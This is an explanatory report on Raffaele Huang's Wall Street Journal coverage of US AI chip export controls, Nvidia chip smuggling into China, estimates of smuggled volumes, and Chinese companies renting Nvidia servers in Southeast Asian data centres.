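# Raffaele Huang's Wall Street Journal reporting on Chinese AI and chip controls

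## The reporter, the export rules and the case for restricting chips

Raffaele Huang is a Wall Street Journal reporter in Singapore who covers Asia's technology companies. Since 2024 he and several colleagues have written about how Chinese AI companies get computing power while the United States restricts the chips that supply it. Those chips, known as AI chips or GPUs, do many calculations in parallel, and companies use them by the thousand to train and run AI models. US export controls require a government licence to sell the more powerful ones to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules.

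The controls are meant to make advanced chips scarce in China, but it is hard to tell from Washington whether they are. BIS knows which sales it has licensed but much less about what brokers in third countries have done with servers, and journalists have supplied some of that information. Senate and House committees have cited the Journal's reporting, according to the National Press Foundation, a US organisation that trains journalists and gives awards. Individual lawmakers have used the reporting in calls for tighter controls.

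### Career and awards

Raffaele Huang worked in Beijing before Singapore, mainly covering corporate news about cars and technology, according to his National Press Foundation biography. The foundation gave the Journal its 2024 Hinrich Foundation Award for Distinguished Reporting on Trade, as Roush reported in January 2025 in *WSJ wins NPF award for trade reporting*. Huang shared the credit with Liza Lin and Stu Woo for a series with three strands.

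One strand of the reporting concerned a campaign that the Journal called "Delete America". The reporters obtained Document 79, a 2022 Chinese government directive that orders state-owned companies to replace American and other foreign software in their IT systems by 2027. The directive shows that China's ambition for self-reliance reaches well beyond semiconductors. But because it covers software rather than chips, and dates from the same year as the first broad US limits on AI chips, it cannot settle the recurring question of whether the chip controls pushed China towards self-reliance or Beijing was already heading there.

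Another part of the series described how far the Chinese government went to revive Huawei after US trade restrictions hurt its business. Huawei, a telecoms company, now makes Ascend, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's AI chips. The last part, from July 2024, exposed an "underground network sneaking Nvidia chips into China", in the words of the foundation's citation. The series also received an honourable mention for technology reporting in the Society of Publishers in Asia's *The SOPA 2025 Awards for Editorial Excellence* (2025), where the judges singled out its work on the Chinese chip industry and Huawei.

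Raffaele Huang was also a finalist, with fellow Journal reporter Tracy Qu, for international reporting in the 2025 Livingston Awards. The awards go to journalists under 35, and the 2025 round covered work released in 2024, according to the Wallace House Center for Journalists' *Announcing the 2025 Livingston Awards Finalists* (2025). Huang and Qu's entry, *China's Chip Evasions*, consisted of three Journal stories.

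### What the stories rest on

Investigations of this sort combine several kinds of evidence, and they differ a good deal in what a reader can conclude from them.

Contact with sellers provides the most direct evidence. For its 2024 smuggling story, the Journal contacted 25 distributors offering restricted chips. This is good evidence that a market exists and operates almost openly, but poor evidence of its size. Sellers may exaggerate their supply to win business, two brokers may be offering the same hardware, and the largest buyers may never use public advertisements.

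Shipping and corporate records have a different weakness, which is that they usually don't show what happens after delivery. A customs entry identifies the sender, the receiver and the declared goods, and a company filing identifies directors and shareholders, so a reporter can use the two together to connect a small reseller in one country with an owner in another. But a record of servers arriving at a warehouse in Southeast Asia doesn't show whether they are still there, have moved on to China, or are being used by a Chinese customer over the internet.

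Unnamed sources can often say what happened next, and they are hard to avoid on this subject. The Hinrich judges remarked on how vigorously China protects state secrets, and people who describe an employer's chip purchases run obvious risks. But readers cannot judge an unnamed source's motives or how much the source saw. Detail helps somewhat. In *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, Raffaele Huang and Liza Lin (2025) described four engineers flying to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives. They gave the number of drives and the amount of data, which makes invention less likely, though the account covers only one trip by one company.

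Named officials and executives can be held accountable for what they say, sometimes legally, as when a company reports its sales to investors. They also have their own interests, since Nvidia wants to sell chips and BIS wants its rules to look effective.

This reporting is strong on whether a route exists and how it works, but weaker on how many chips travel along it, which is awkward because most of the policy argument is about quantity.

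### The rules on direct sales

BIS issued the first broad limits on 7 October 2022. A chip needed a licence for China if it had both a processing performance score of at least 4,800 and an interconnect speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second. BIS calculates the score by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Interconnect speed is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, needed a licence because it scored 4,992 and had an interconnect speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

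The rules restricted only chips that exceeded both limits, so Nvidia only had to bring its chips below one of them. It slowed the A100's links to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result in China as the A800. It also cut the newer H100's links from 900 gigabytes per second to 400 and called that chip the H800. Both kept their full calculating speed for AI work.

The slower links put Chinese buyers at a disadvantage. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips, which have to swap intermediate results at every step, and a chip with a slow link spends more of its time waiting. Skilled engineers can write software that reduces the waiting by running these exchanges while the chips are still calculating. The Journal put Nvidia's 2023 sales of these modified chips in China at more than $1 billion.

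In October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect test, so a score of 4,800 was now enough by itself to require a licence. BIS also added a measure of performance density, the score divided by the chip's area, to stop buyers from assembling many small chips in place of one big one. The new rule covered the A800 and the H800. Earlier sales remained lawful, so Chinese companies that trained models on H800s in 2024 may not have broken any rule.

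Nvidia's next China-specific chip was the H20. The limit on total processing performance for a chip of its density was 2,400, and the H20 scored 2,368. Since BIS no longer counted interconnect speed, Nvidia left the links at 900 gigabytes per second. It also used faster memory than the H100 has. Memory speed often matters more than processing speed when running a finished model for users, so the H20 is rather good for answering queries, though weak for training.

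| Chip | Processing score | Interconnect (GB per second) | Memory speed (TB per second) | Position in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | Sold freely until October 2023 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3.4 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3.4 | Sold freely until October 2023 |
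| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | Sold freely until April 2025, then under licence |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 4.8 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

Policy then changed sharply more than once. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Trump administration announced in May it would not enforce. In April 2025 the government began to require a licence for the H20, which in practice stopped sales. *Nvidia CEO visits Beijing after U.S. bars chip sales to China* (Tam and Tam, 2025) reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, flew to Beijing shortly afterwards. Nvidia wrote down $5.5 billion of inventory. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) recounts how, three months after imposing the licence requirement, the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments.

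The larger change came in December 2025, when President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has more than six times the processing performance of the H20 by BIS's measure. It belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, as does the H100. The permission did not cover the newer Blackwell generation. In January 2026 BIS began to review H200 applications case by case, subject to security conditions. The arrangement also routed the chips from Taiwan, where they are made, through the United States, which applied a 25 per cent tariff before they went on to China.

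Deliveries lagged behind licences. BIS approved the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but the government records carry the note "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

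Sales picked up after that but then stopped. On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, who had become Nvidia's interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned that month, told analysts that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October. She said it had stopped shipping them and left them out of its forecast. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) carried the same announcement. Going into December 2026, Nvidia is making no direct sales of the H200 to China, although Washington permits some.

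The most likely explanation is Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports, which are meant to reduce China's dependence on American technology. AsiaOne reported that about 600,000 of the chips were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had obtained roughly 10,000 each. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion, since dividing one by the other gives $4,000 a chip, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Either Nvidia has not yet counted most of that stock as sold, or the chips reached Hong Kong in some other way. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so if the stockpile is as large as reported, China's own restrictions are keeping those chips out of mainland data centres.

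### The case for the controls, in three premises

The purpose of the rules has changed less than their content. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, describes a trend since October 2022 towards limiting the processing capacity that companies headquartered in China can obtain to build and run frontier AI models, for both military and civilian use. John Moolenaar, a supporter of the controls who chairs the House committee on competition with China, said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that tighter rules would "help protect America's lead in the AI race".

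For that to follow, three things have to be true:

1. Restricted chips stay out of China.
2. Chinese firms cannot use restricted chips elsewhere.
3. China cannot do as well without them.

This framework is for sorting the evidence; Raffaele Huang does not argue for it, and his reporting does not depend on it. Taken literally, the premises are too easy to refute, since a single smuggled server would disprove the first. They are more useful as claims of degree: few enough chips get in, little enough computing happens abroad, and the substitutes are bad enough that China's AI companies end up well behind where they would otherwise be.

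On that reading, proof that smugglers exist does little to weaken the claim that chips stay out. The claim would be weaker if the smuggled supply were large compared with the chips China buys lawfully or makes itself. Similar prices for a banned chip in Shenzhen and California would also indicate that the ban is not making it scarce.

Computing abroad needs a separate test because it can be legal. A Chinese company that rents Nvidia servers in Malaysia does not bring any chips into China. It would be telling if Chinese developers were training their leading models in foreign data centres at a scale they could not manage at home. BIS evidently took this possibility seriously, since in November 2026 it issued a rule to stop companies from getting round the controls through remote computing (BIS, 2026).

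The claim about substitutes is the hardest to test. An excellent Chinese model is evidence against it only if the developer trained the model on Chinese chips or weakened American ones. If the developer used smuggled H100s or rented servers in another country, the model's quality is evidence against one of the other premises instead. A fair test would also consider cost and volume, because chips that perform well in a demonstration are of limited use if Huawei cannot make enough of them.

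A busy black market weakens the premise that export controls can keep Nvidia chips out of China, but it strengthens the premise that China's own chips are inferior. Buyers who pay extra and take legal risks for Nvidia chips evidently do not consider domestic ones good enough. Beijing's reluctance to admit the H200 suggests that domestic chips may be adequate, although a government may accept worse chips for some years to build up its own industry.

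Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia, took the opposite view in May 2025, saying "Export control was a failure" (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*). He had billions of dollars at stake, which is a reason to check his claim but not to dismiss it. A critic could also accept all three premises and still oppose the controls, arguing that lost sales weaken American chipmakers and give Huawei a protected market.

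Evidence that chips are getting past the export rules wouldn't settle the debate in supporters' favor either. Lawmakers who cited the Journal's reporting took it as a reason to tighten the rules, but an opponent can take the same stories as proof that the rules are futile. The two sides disagree about how many chips get through and whether better enforcement could reduce that number without too great a burden.

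## Nvidia chips smuggled into China

In July 2024 Raffaele Huang wrote about a Chinese student who was paid $100 per chip to carry six Nvidia chips from Singapore. Each chip was worth tens of thousands of dollars, so the fee added less than 1 per cent to the cost. The Journal also found more than 70 distributors openly advertising what they said were restricted Nvidia products, according to Semafor's *China's underground AI chip market* (2024). Buyers could usually get the chips within weeks. Some sellers offered whole servers containing eight high-end chips for about $300,000.

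The story showed that chips get into China, but not how many. The Journal contacted 25 of the 70 distributors, and many sellers had dozens of chips a month. *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of smuggling through 2025 by the research group Epoch AI, describes the story as vague about total volumes. If all 70 distributors sold three dozen chips a month, they would have sold about 30,000 a year. The real number could be much lower or higher, since advertisements are a poor guide to the size of the market.

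Semafor, summarizing the reporting, wrote that the quantities were too small for a tech giant but could meet the needs of a start-up or a small research institution. A company training a leading model needs thousands of chips in one place. If all the sellers dealt in such small quantities, the trade would help Chinese laboratories but would do little to defeat the controls' purpose.

Reported prices are mixed evidence of scarcity. Grunewald and Fist (2025) concluded from press reports that smuggled chips cost not much more than chips bought legally in the United States, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The $300,000 server reported by the Journal works out to $37,500 a chip. But The New York Times reported an order of about 2,000 chips for $103 million, or more than $50,000 each, and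 Epoch AI puts the manufacturer's price for the same goods at about half that. The ban seems to make chips more expensive, at least on some large orders, but not unobtainable.

In early March 2025, The Wall Street Journal published a story by Raffaele Huang and Liza Lin headlined *Chinese Buyers Are Ordering Nvidia's Newest AI Chips, Defying U.S. Curbs*. Nvidia had launched the chips, called Blackwells, in December 2024, so the black market was taking orders for them within about three months. This is a different problem for the controls from the one in the 2024 story. The controls are meant to limit Chinese buyers to weaker hardware, and Grunewald and Fist estimated that the best banned chip was about seven times as good for training as the best one Nvidia could legally sell in China.

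Later evidence suggests that many of the Blackwell chips ordered did reach China. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that smugglers had brought in more than $1 billion of AI chips since April, when Washington stopped sales of the H20. It described the B200, a Blackwell chip, as the most sought-after model and said it was widely available.

### From a count of sellers to an estimate

Grunewald and Fist used the 2024 story to estimate how many chips smugglers brought into China that year. They modelled two routes. In the first, many small sellers buy through shell companies in other countries and relabel the goods before shipping them on. In the second, a cloud company in Southeast Asia buys in bulk and sends part of its stock to China. They gave the first route most of the weight because most press reports describe it.

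Grunewald and Fist estimated small sellers' sales by multiplying the number of sellers by what each sells in a year. They started from the Journal's figure of 70 sellers, and their own search of three Chinese online platforms found about as many. They assumed the true number could plausibly be half or double that and settled on a range of 38 to 150. They also wrote that the reporters had been able to "verify" 25 sellers. This is a stronger claim than the "direct contact" that Epoch AI quotes from the story, because a seller who answers a reporter's message may still have nothing to sell.

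The figures for sales per seller came mostly from other outlets. The low estimate of 17 chips a month is based on the average across press reports, and the high estimate of 1,000 a month is based on the larger regular orders. That amounts to 204 to 12,000 chips per seller a year.

A rough version of the sum takes the geometric midpoint of each range, the number that is the same multiple of the low end as the high end is of it:

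- Sellers: √(38 × 150) ≈ 75
- Chips per seller per year: √(204 × 12,000) ≈ 1,565
- Total, before rounding the midpoints: about 118,000 chips a year

Some buyers arrange their own imports without these sellers. Epoch AI, which uses both ranges in its own model, assumes that sellers handle about 82 per cent of the trade. Dividing 118,000 by 0.82 gives about 144,000.

The full CNAS model draws thousands of random values from such ranges and arrives at a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024. The rough sum is close to that, but the match doesn't imply much precision. The high end of the range is four times the low end for the number of sellers and almost 60 times for sales per seller, so most of the uncertainty is in a quantity that the Journal's story did not supply. And 1,565 chips a year is 130 a month, more than the "dozens" that the Journal reported for many sellers, so the estimate holds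 only if some dealers are much bigger than the ones who advertise.

Grunewald and Fist's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up 10 per cent of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a range from 1 to 40 per cent. Most of the rest came from H20s, which were then legal, and from Huawei's Ascend chips. By these estimates, smuggling had weakened the first premise, that restricted chips stay out of China, but had not yet made it untenable.

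### The billion-dollar cases

Jensen Huang said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and on another occasion dismissed such reports as "tall tales". In CyberScoop's *We’re only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg*, Jack Burnham, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, contrasted those remarks with a series of federal indictments.

The largest case came in March 2026, when prosecutors charged three people connected with Supermicro, a US server maker, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send its servers to China through a front company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors say the defendants stocked warehouses with fake products to fool US authorities. One defendant, Supermicro co-founder Wally Liaw, has pleaded not guilty (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). Supermicro itself is not a defendant.

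The $2.5 billion figure covers sales to the front company. Prosecutors allege that most of the servers eventually went to China, but Epoch AI found that the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of them there, all from April and May 2025.

The evidence for smaller cases is stronger. According to a plea deal, a company called Hao Global diverted 1,776 H100s that are believed to have reached China. In Florida, prosecutors told a court that a sham property company had sent 400 A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia, and that law enforcement had stopped two further shipments. Prosecutors also allege that three people used fake buyers in Thailand to place a $170 million order in October 2023, which one company's compliance checks stopped before anything shipped.

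Jensen Huang's statement was already hard to defend when he made it. By the end of 2024, the Journal, The New York Times, The Information and the Financial Times had each reported large-scale smuggling. Press reports alone may not be proof, but a plea deal also supports them.

By May 2026 Nvidia was making a more modest argument. A spokesperson told Gerut that the company's checks had led to prosecutions and that diversion was "a recipe for failure", since Nvidia does not support or repair smuggled systems. The second point has some merit, because a large cluster needs constant maintenance and a buyer without the manufacturer's help will get less out of it. But customers who place orders of $100 million or more evidently think they can run the systems without that help.

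Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres, may be a bigger case than Supermicro, though the facts are less settled. *L'azzardo cinese di Jensen Huang* (Emont, Woo and colleagues, 2026), the Italian version of a Journal article that Patricia Kowsmann and Raffaele Huang co-wrote, draws on documents about Megaspeed's shipments. According to these documents, the company arranged to send nearly $12 billion of high-end Nvidia chips to Chinese companies between March 2024 and June 2025. They list orders for hundreds of thousands of chips but do not record how many arrived or where the chips came from. Megaspeed says its business is legal, its supply chain complies with US export controls and it has hired outside lawyers to investigate.

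Import data give some reason to doubt that Megaspeed delivered the full $12 billion. Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch AI, counted at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed imported between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Either many of the orders went unfilled or most of the chips came through someone else.

The same Bloomberg investigation found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, while Nvidia's own inspection of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, or some may have been in a warehouse. Nvidia says it cut Megaspeed off in 2025, but *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg later found $787 million of imports after the cutoff.

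Reuters obtained another set of Megaspeed records, covering 110 internal contract approvals worth about $13.3 billion. *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the records do not show any hardware reaching China. The total includes deposits and overlapping deals. Several of the biggest entries involve a deal for a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, to use chips in foreign data centres. Such use would count against the second premise, that Chinese firms cannot use restricted chips elsewhere, but not against the first. Washington put Megaspeed and the Alibaba subsidiary on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026. Alibaba denies that its subsidiary diverted chips.

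Megaspeed became widely known after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's CEO on 12 November, following reports of an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to him. US intelligence officials suspect her of working for China. ABC News' *Timeline of the stunning fall of powerful Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) credits The New York Times with first reporting that the secretary of state had briefed President Trump on the matter. The espionage allegation is unproven, and the Chinese government calls it "purely unsubstantiated", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Jensen Huang steps down as Nvidia CEO, suspected spy Alice Huang still*. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, saying that he posed no national security risk. Its own investigation continues, as does a civil inquiry by the US securities regulator. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*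 (Nolan, 2026) credits the Journal with reporting the civil inquiry.

### Why the estimates range so widely

Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026, after the Supermicro indictment but before the Megaspeed documents came out. Its median estimate is that the chips smuggled into China through the end of 2025 had the combined processing capacity of 660,000 H100s, or about a third of all the computing power in the country.

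Epoch AI's estimate is almost five times the CNAS figure, but the two are close for 2024 alone. The CNAS estimate covers only that year and counts every chip as one. Epoch AI's also covers 2025, when smugglers moved many more Blackwells, and counts a B200 as about two and a half H100s.

| Estimate | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist, chips in 2024 | 140,000 | 20,000 to 800,000 |
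| Epoch AI, chips in 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| Epoch AI, chips in 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000 to 751,000 |
| Epoch AI, H100-equivalents through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement between the CNAS and Epoch AI estimates is weaker support than it appears. Epoch AI averages two calculations, and one of them reuses the CNAS ranges for sellers and sales. Those ranges rely on the Journal's count of 70 sellers, so if that count was badly off, the error would affect both estimates.

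Epoch AI's other calculation is more independent. It starts from alleged diversions in indictments and press investigations, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI then discounts for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, and scales the result up for undetected smuggling.

The last step widens the range the most. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and reporters have detected between 10 and 80 per cent of the trade. At 80 per cent, every 100 known chips imply 125 in all, and at 10 per cent they imply 1,000. No one has a good way to narrow this down, because smugglers hide the evidence needed to do so.

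Supermicro and Megaspeed also make up roughly nine-tenths of the list, and no court has ruled on either case. For Megaspeed, Epoch AI allowed for zero to 50,000 diverted chips. Emont and colleagues described documents listing orders for hundreds of thousands. The estimate is probably too low if Megaspeed delivered even a third of those to China, and probably too high if its missing chips turn up in Malaysia.

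Records of individual shipments confirm only a tiny part of these totals. C4ADS (2026), a US organisation that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. The procurement records are valuable because most other evidence includes little about the buyers. However, they cover only six months and chips named in the documents, so the small total does not mean that the trade is small.

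Even the bottom of Epoch AI's range, 290,000 H100-equivalents, is about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself. Judged by the size of smuggled supply relative to lawful supply, the first premise was weaker by the end of 2025 than in 2024. Most of China's computing power still came from sources other than smuggling, though, unless the true figure is near the top of the range.

### The stories in Washington

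Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cited the Blackwell story in written testimony to the House Science Committee on 8 April 2025, five weeks after the Journal published it. Grunewald and Fist cited both smuggling stories in June 2025 to support stricter enforcement.

They argue that chips get past the controls because hardly anyone enforces them. BIS spent about $55 million on export enforcement in 2024 and had one officer to cover Southeast Asia and Australasia. Exporters also have little reason to look closely at their customers, since they face criminal penalties only for wilful violations. A sceptic could answer that smuggling is so profitable that smugglers would find a way round a bigger agency too. That is hard to judge while the agency is so small, but the alleged $170 million order that failed on a compliance check suggests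 that scrutiny helps.

Congress has since given BIS another $44 million to fight illicit exports, and the administration has asked for $450 million for fiscal 2027, according to Gerut. Lawmakers were also considering several chip bills in May 2026. By then they could also cite indictments, so it is difficult to say how much the Journal's work contributed. Emont and colleagues reported that the members of Congress who wanted to close the remaining loopholes gained ground after Jensen Huang's resignation.

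One of the bills, the Chip Security Act, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location, which Grunewald and Fist also recommend. Location verification would show whether the servers in the Megaspeed case are in Malaysia or China, which is still unknown, but it would not show who is using them.

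## Chinese companies using Nvidia chips outside China

A Chinese company can train a model on Nvidia chips outside China by renting servers in a foreign data centre. It either operates them over the internet or flies engineers and data to the site. This practice, called remote access, was generally legal until November 2026, unlike smuggling.

People in the industry told Raffaele Huang and Liza Lin in June 2025 that smuggling had become harder, partly because of US pressure, and that this was pushing companies to work abroad. But Epoch AI estimates that more chips were smuggled in 2025 than in 2024, so both routes probably grew.

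### Why renting was legal

In 2009 BIS issued an opinion that its export regulations did not apply to selling computing capacity through the cloud. It confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The reasoning is that a customer who sends data to a server and gets results back has not received the server.

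BIS already required a licence to supply an advanced chip to any company headquartered in China, even if the chip was going to Malaysia. But a Malaysian company could buy the same chip and rent it to a Chinese company, so these deals depended on finding an owner headquartered outside China.

Lawyers said such deals were legal as long as the Chinese company didn't directly use the chips to help with military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, according to ZeroHedge's *How China Grabbed Nvidia Racks Through Secret Jakarta Loophole*, a summary of one of the Journal's stories. In May 2025 the Trump administration warned US companies to take steps to stop customers from training Chinese models on American chips. The warning left sellers to do the checking, though they are often several intermediaries away from the user.

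### Four deals

The Journal described four such arrangements between August 2024 and March 2026. Raffaele Huang and Lin wrote the June 2025 story. Other outlets summarized the remaining three and credited them only to the Journal.

The August 2024 story was about brokers who find foreign servers for Chinese engineers, some of whom used cryptocurrency methods to hide their identities. Derek Aw, a former Bitcoin miner, persuaded investors in the United States and Dubai to help buy servers with H100 chips. His company put more than 300 of the servers in an Australian data centre, where they ran AI work for a company in Beijing. Lawyers told the Journal that the buyers, sellers and brokers in this trade were not breaking the law, according to Quartz's *Nvidia chips are banned in China*.

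The engineers who flew to Malaysia with hard drives in March 2025 worked for a Chinese developer that had rented about 300 servers there. They carried 80 terabytes of training data because sending it over the internet could have taken months. At a steady 100 megabits a second, for example, the transfer would take about 74 days. The results totaled only several hundred gigabytes, including the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Five hundred gigabytes would take about 11 hours to send at that speed.

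The engineers split the drives between four suitcases to avoid suspicion at customs. The developer had first rented through a subsidiary in Singapore, but when Nvidia and its vendors began to check end users more strictly, the data centre asked it to use a Malaysian company instead. The developer registered one in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. Huang and Lin wrote that the layers of intermediaries made it hard to tell whether anyone was breaking US rules or guidance.

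The third story, published on 12 November 2025, was headlined *How a Chinese AI Company Worked Around U.S. Rules*. Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, bought 32 server racks from Aivres, a Silicon Valley server maker, for about $100 million. The racks hold 72 Blackwell chips each, or 2,304 in total. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, Indosat bought the racks only after Aivres had helped it find a customer, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech. INF Tech planned to train models for finance and scientific research.

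PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* wrongly says that the servers were "delivered to Chinese shores". According to ZeroHedge's summary, they arrived in Indonesia by October, and Tom's Hardware describes INF Tech as renting from Indosat. PC Gamer itself reports that export lawyers thought the arrangement complied with US rules, which they could hardly have said about unlicensed Blackwell chips sent to China.

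Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the U.S. government blacklisted in 2023, owns one-third of Aivres's parent company. But Aivres is an American company, so the blacklisting did not stop it from buying Nvidia chips.

Aivres was also the supplier in the largest deal. In March 2026 the Journal reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was working with Aolani Cloud to install about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia. The systems would contain roughly 36,000 B200 chips and cost more than $2.5 billion, according to The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips*. Aolani would own and operate the cluster. Nvidia considered it legal for ByteDance to use the cluster if Aolani built it in line with export controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*.

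This plan was ambitious for Aolani, which told the Journal it was then running about $100 million of hardware. The Decoder reported in *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* that ByteDance was also discussing more capacity in Indonesia.

| Story | Owner of the chips | User | Location | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Derek Aw's company and investors | A Beijing company | Australia | About 2,400 | 2,400 |
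| June 2025 | Not named | A Chinese AI developer | Malaysia | About 2,400 | Model not given |
| November 2025 | Indosat | INF Tech | Indonesia | 2,304 | 5,800 |
| March 2026 | Aolani Cloud | ByteDance | Malaysia | 36,000 (planned) | 90,000 |

The first two chip counts assume eight chips per server, and the last column counts each B200 as two and a half H100s, which is Epoch AI's rate. On this basis, the ByteDance plan is more than eight times the size of the other three deals combined. The earlier deals could supply a start-up or one team at a larger company. ByteDance's plan would give one of China's biggest AI developers a large cluster of chips that can't be sold directly to China even under the relaxed rules.

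### How much Chinese computing happens abroad

Four deals are too few to test the premise that Chinese firms cannot use restricted chips outside China, but broader estimates suggest that it was badly wrong by 2026. Overseas data centres supply about 30 per cent of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms, according to Sigrid Wang, an analyst at Hutong Research quoted in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had projected that this overseas capacity would grow from about one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million at the end of 2027. By comparison, Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled into China through 2025 is 660,000.

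James Chai, a researcher at the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, told Emont and colleagues that Chinese demand explains the enormous size of Southeast Asia's data centres. Huang and Lin reported that Malaysia imported $3.4 billion of AI chips and other processors from Taiwan in March and April 2025, more than in all of 2024. They also described a fund that found customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia and then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers for a site in Malaysia. One investor said he was told to "move fast before the rules tighten up".

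Nvidia's accounts show only some of this demand. The company attributed 7 per cent of its revenue from January to July 2026 to China. Culper Research estimated that Chinese demand, including indirect business, made up more than 20 per cent of revenue in the last fiscal year. Culper is a short-seller, which profits if a company's shares fall, so it has a reason to make Nvidia look exposed to China.

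Some of this capacity doesn't give China anything the controls were meant to deny. ByteDance, which has a large business outside China, planned to use the Malaysian cluster partly to serve customers around the world. The 30 per cent figure doesn't separate serving those customers from training models to take back to China.

### What a developer gives up by renting

Engineers told Emont and colleagues that having the chips in China makes it easier to test, train and refine powerful models. Researchers who can reach their own machines at any time can retry a failed experiment the same afternoon. Before the Malaysian trip, the developer's staff spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and adjusting the training program, because they knew that big changes would be difficult once the data had left the country.

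Renting also gives others some control over a Chinese company's access to chips. The Malaysian data centre made its customer set up a new company. A data centre can also lose its own suppliers or lenders, and governments can change the rules. By contrast, Washington can't easily stop the owner of a smuggled server from using it, though the server has no warranty.

These costs probably matter less to a company like ByteDance, which can afford permanent staff and fast connections abroad, than to a start-up sending people through customs with hard drives. Foreign data centres eased the shortage but did not end it. Semafor's *ByteDance sidesteps US restrictions to buy Nvidia chips* (2026) reported that Chinese executives were still saying in March 2026 that US restrictions were stifling the country's AI development.

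### The dispute over foreign data centres

Nvidia argues that the United States is better off if the world's cloud services run on American chips. It says that its sales abroad keep customers on US technology and support well-paid American jobs, and that a ban would leave the market to Chinese competitors such as Huawei. A related security argument is that Washington has leverage over customers who depend on American chips. The US government can cut off a data centre in Malaysia from future supplies much more easily than it can find servers hidden in China.

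Critics reply that the controls were meant to deny China computing power, and that developers can do much the same things with the chips wherever they are located. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, told Congress that cloud access gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions. His bill to extend export controls to remote access has passed the House, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Thea Kendler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President Biden, told the Journal that officials there had been "consistently concerned" about such access.

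The leverage argument works only if Washington uses its leverage in time. Once a developer has trained a model in Malaysia, it can carry the parameters home on a hard drive, and cutting off the data centre afterwards would only make the next model harder to train. The argument is stronger for companies that need foreign chips every day to serve users, because a cutoff would affect them immediately.

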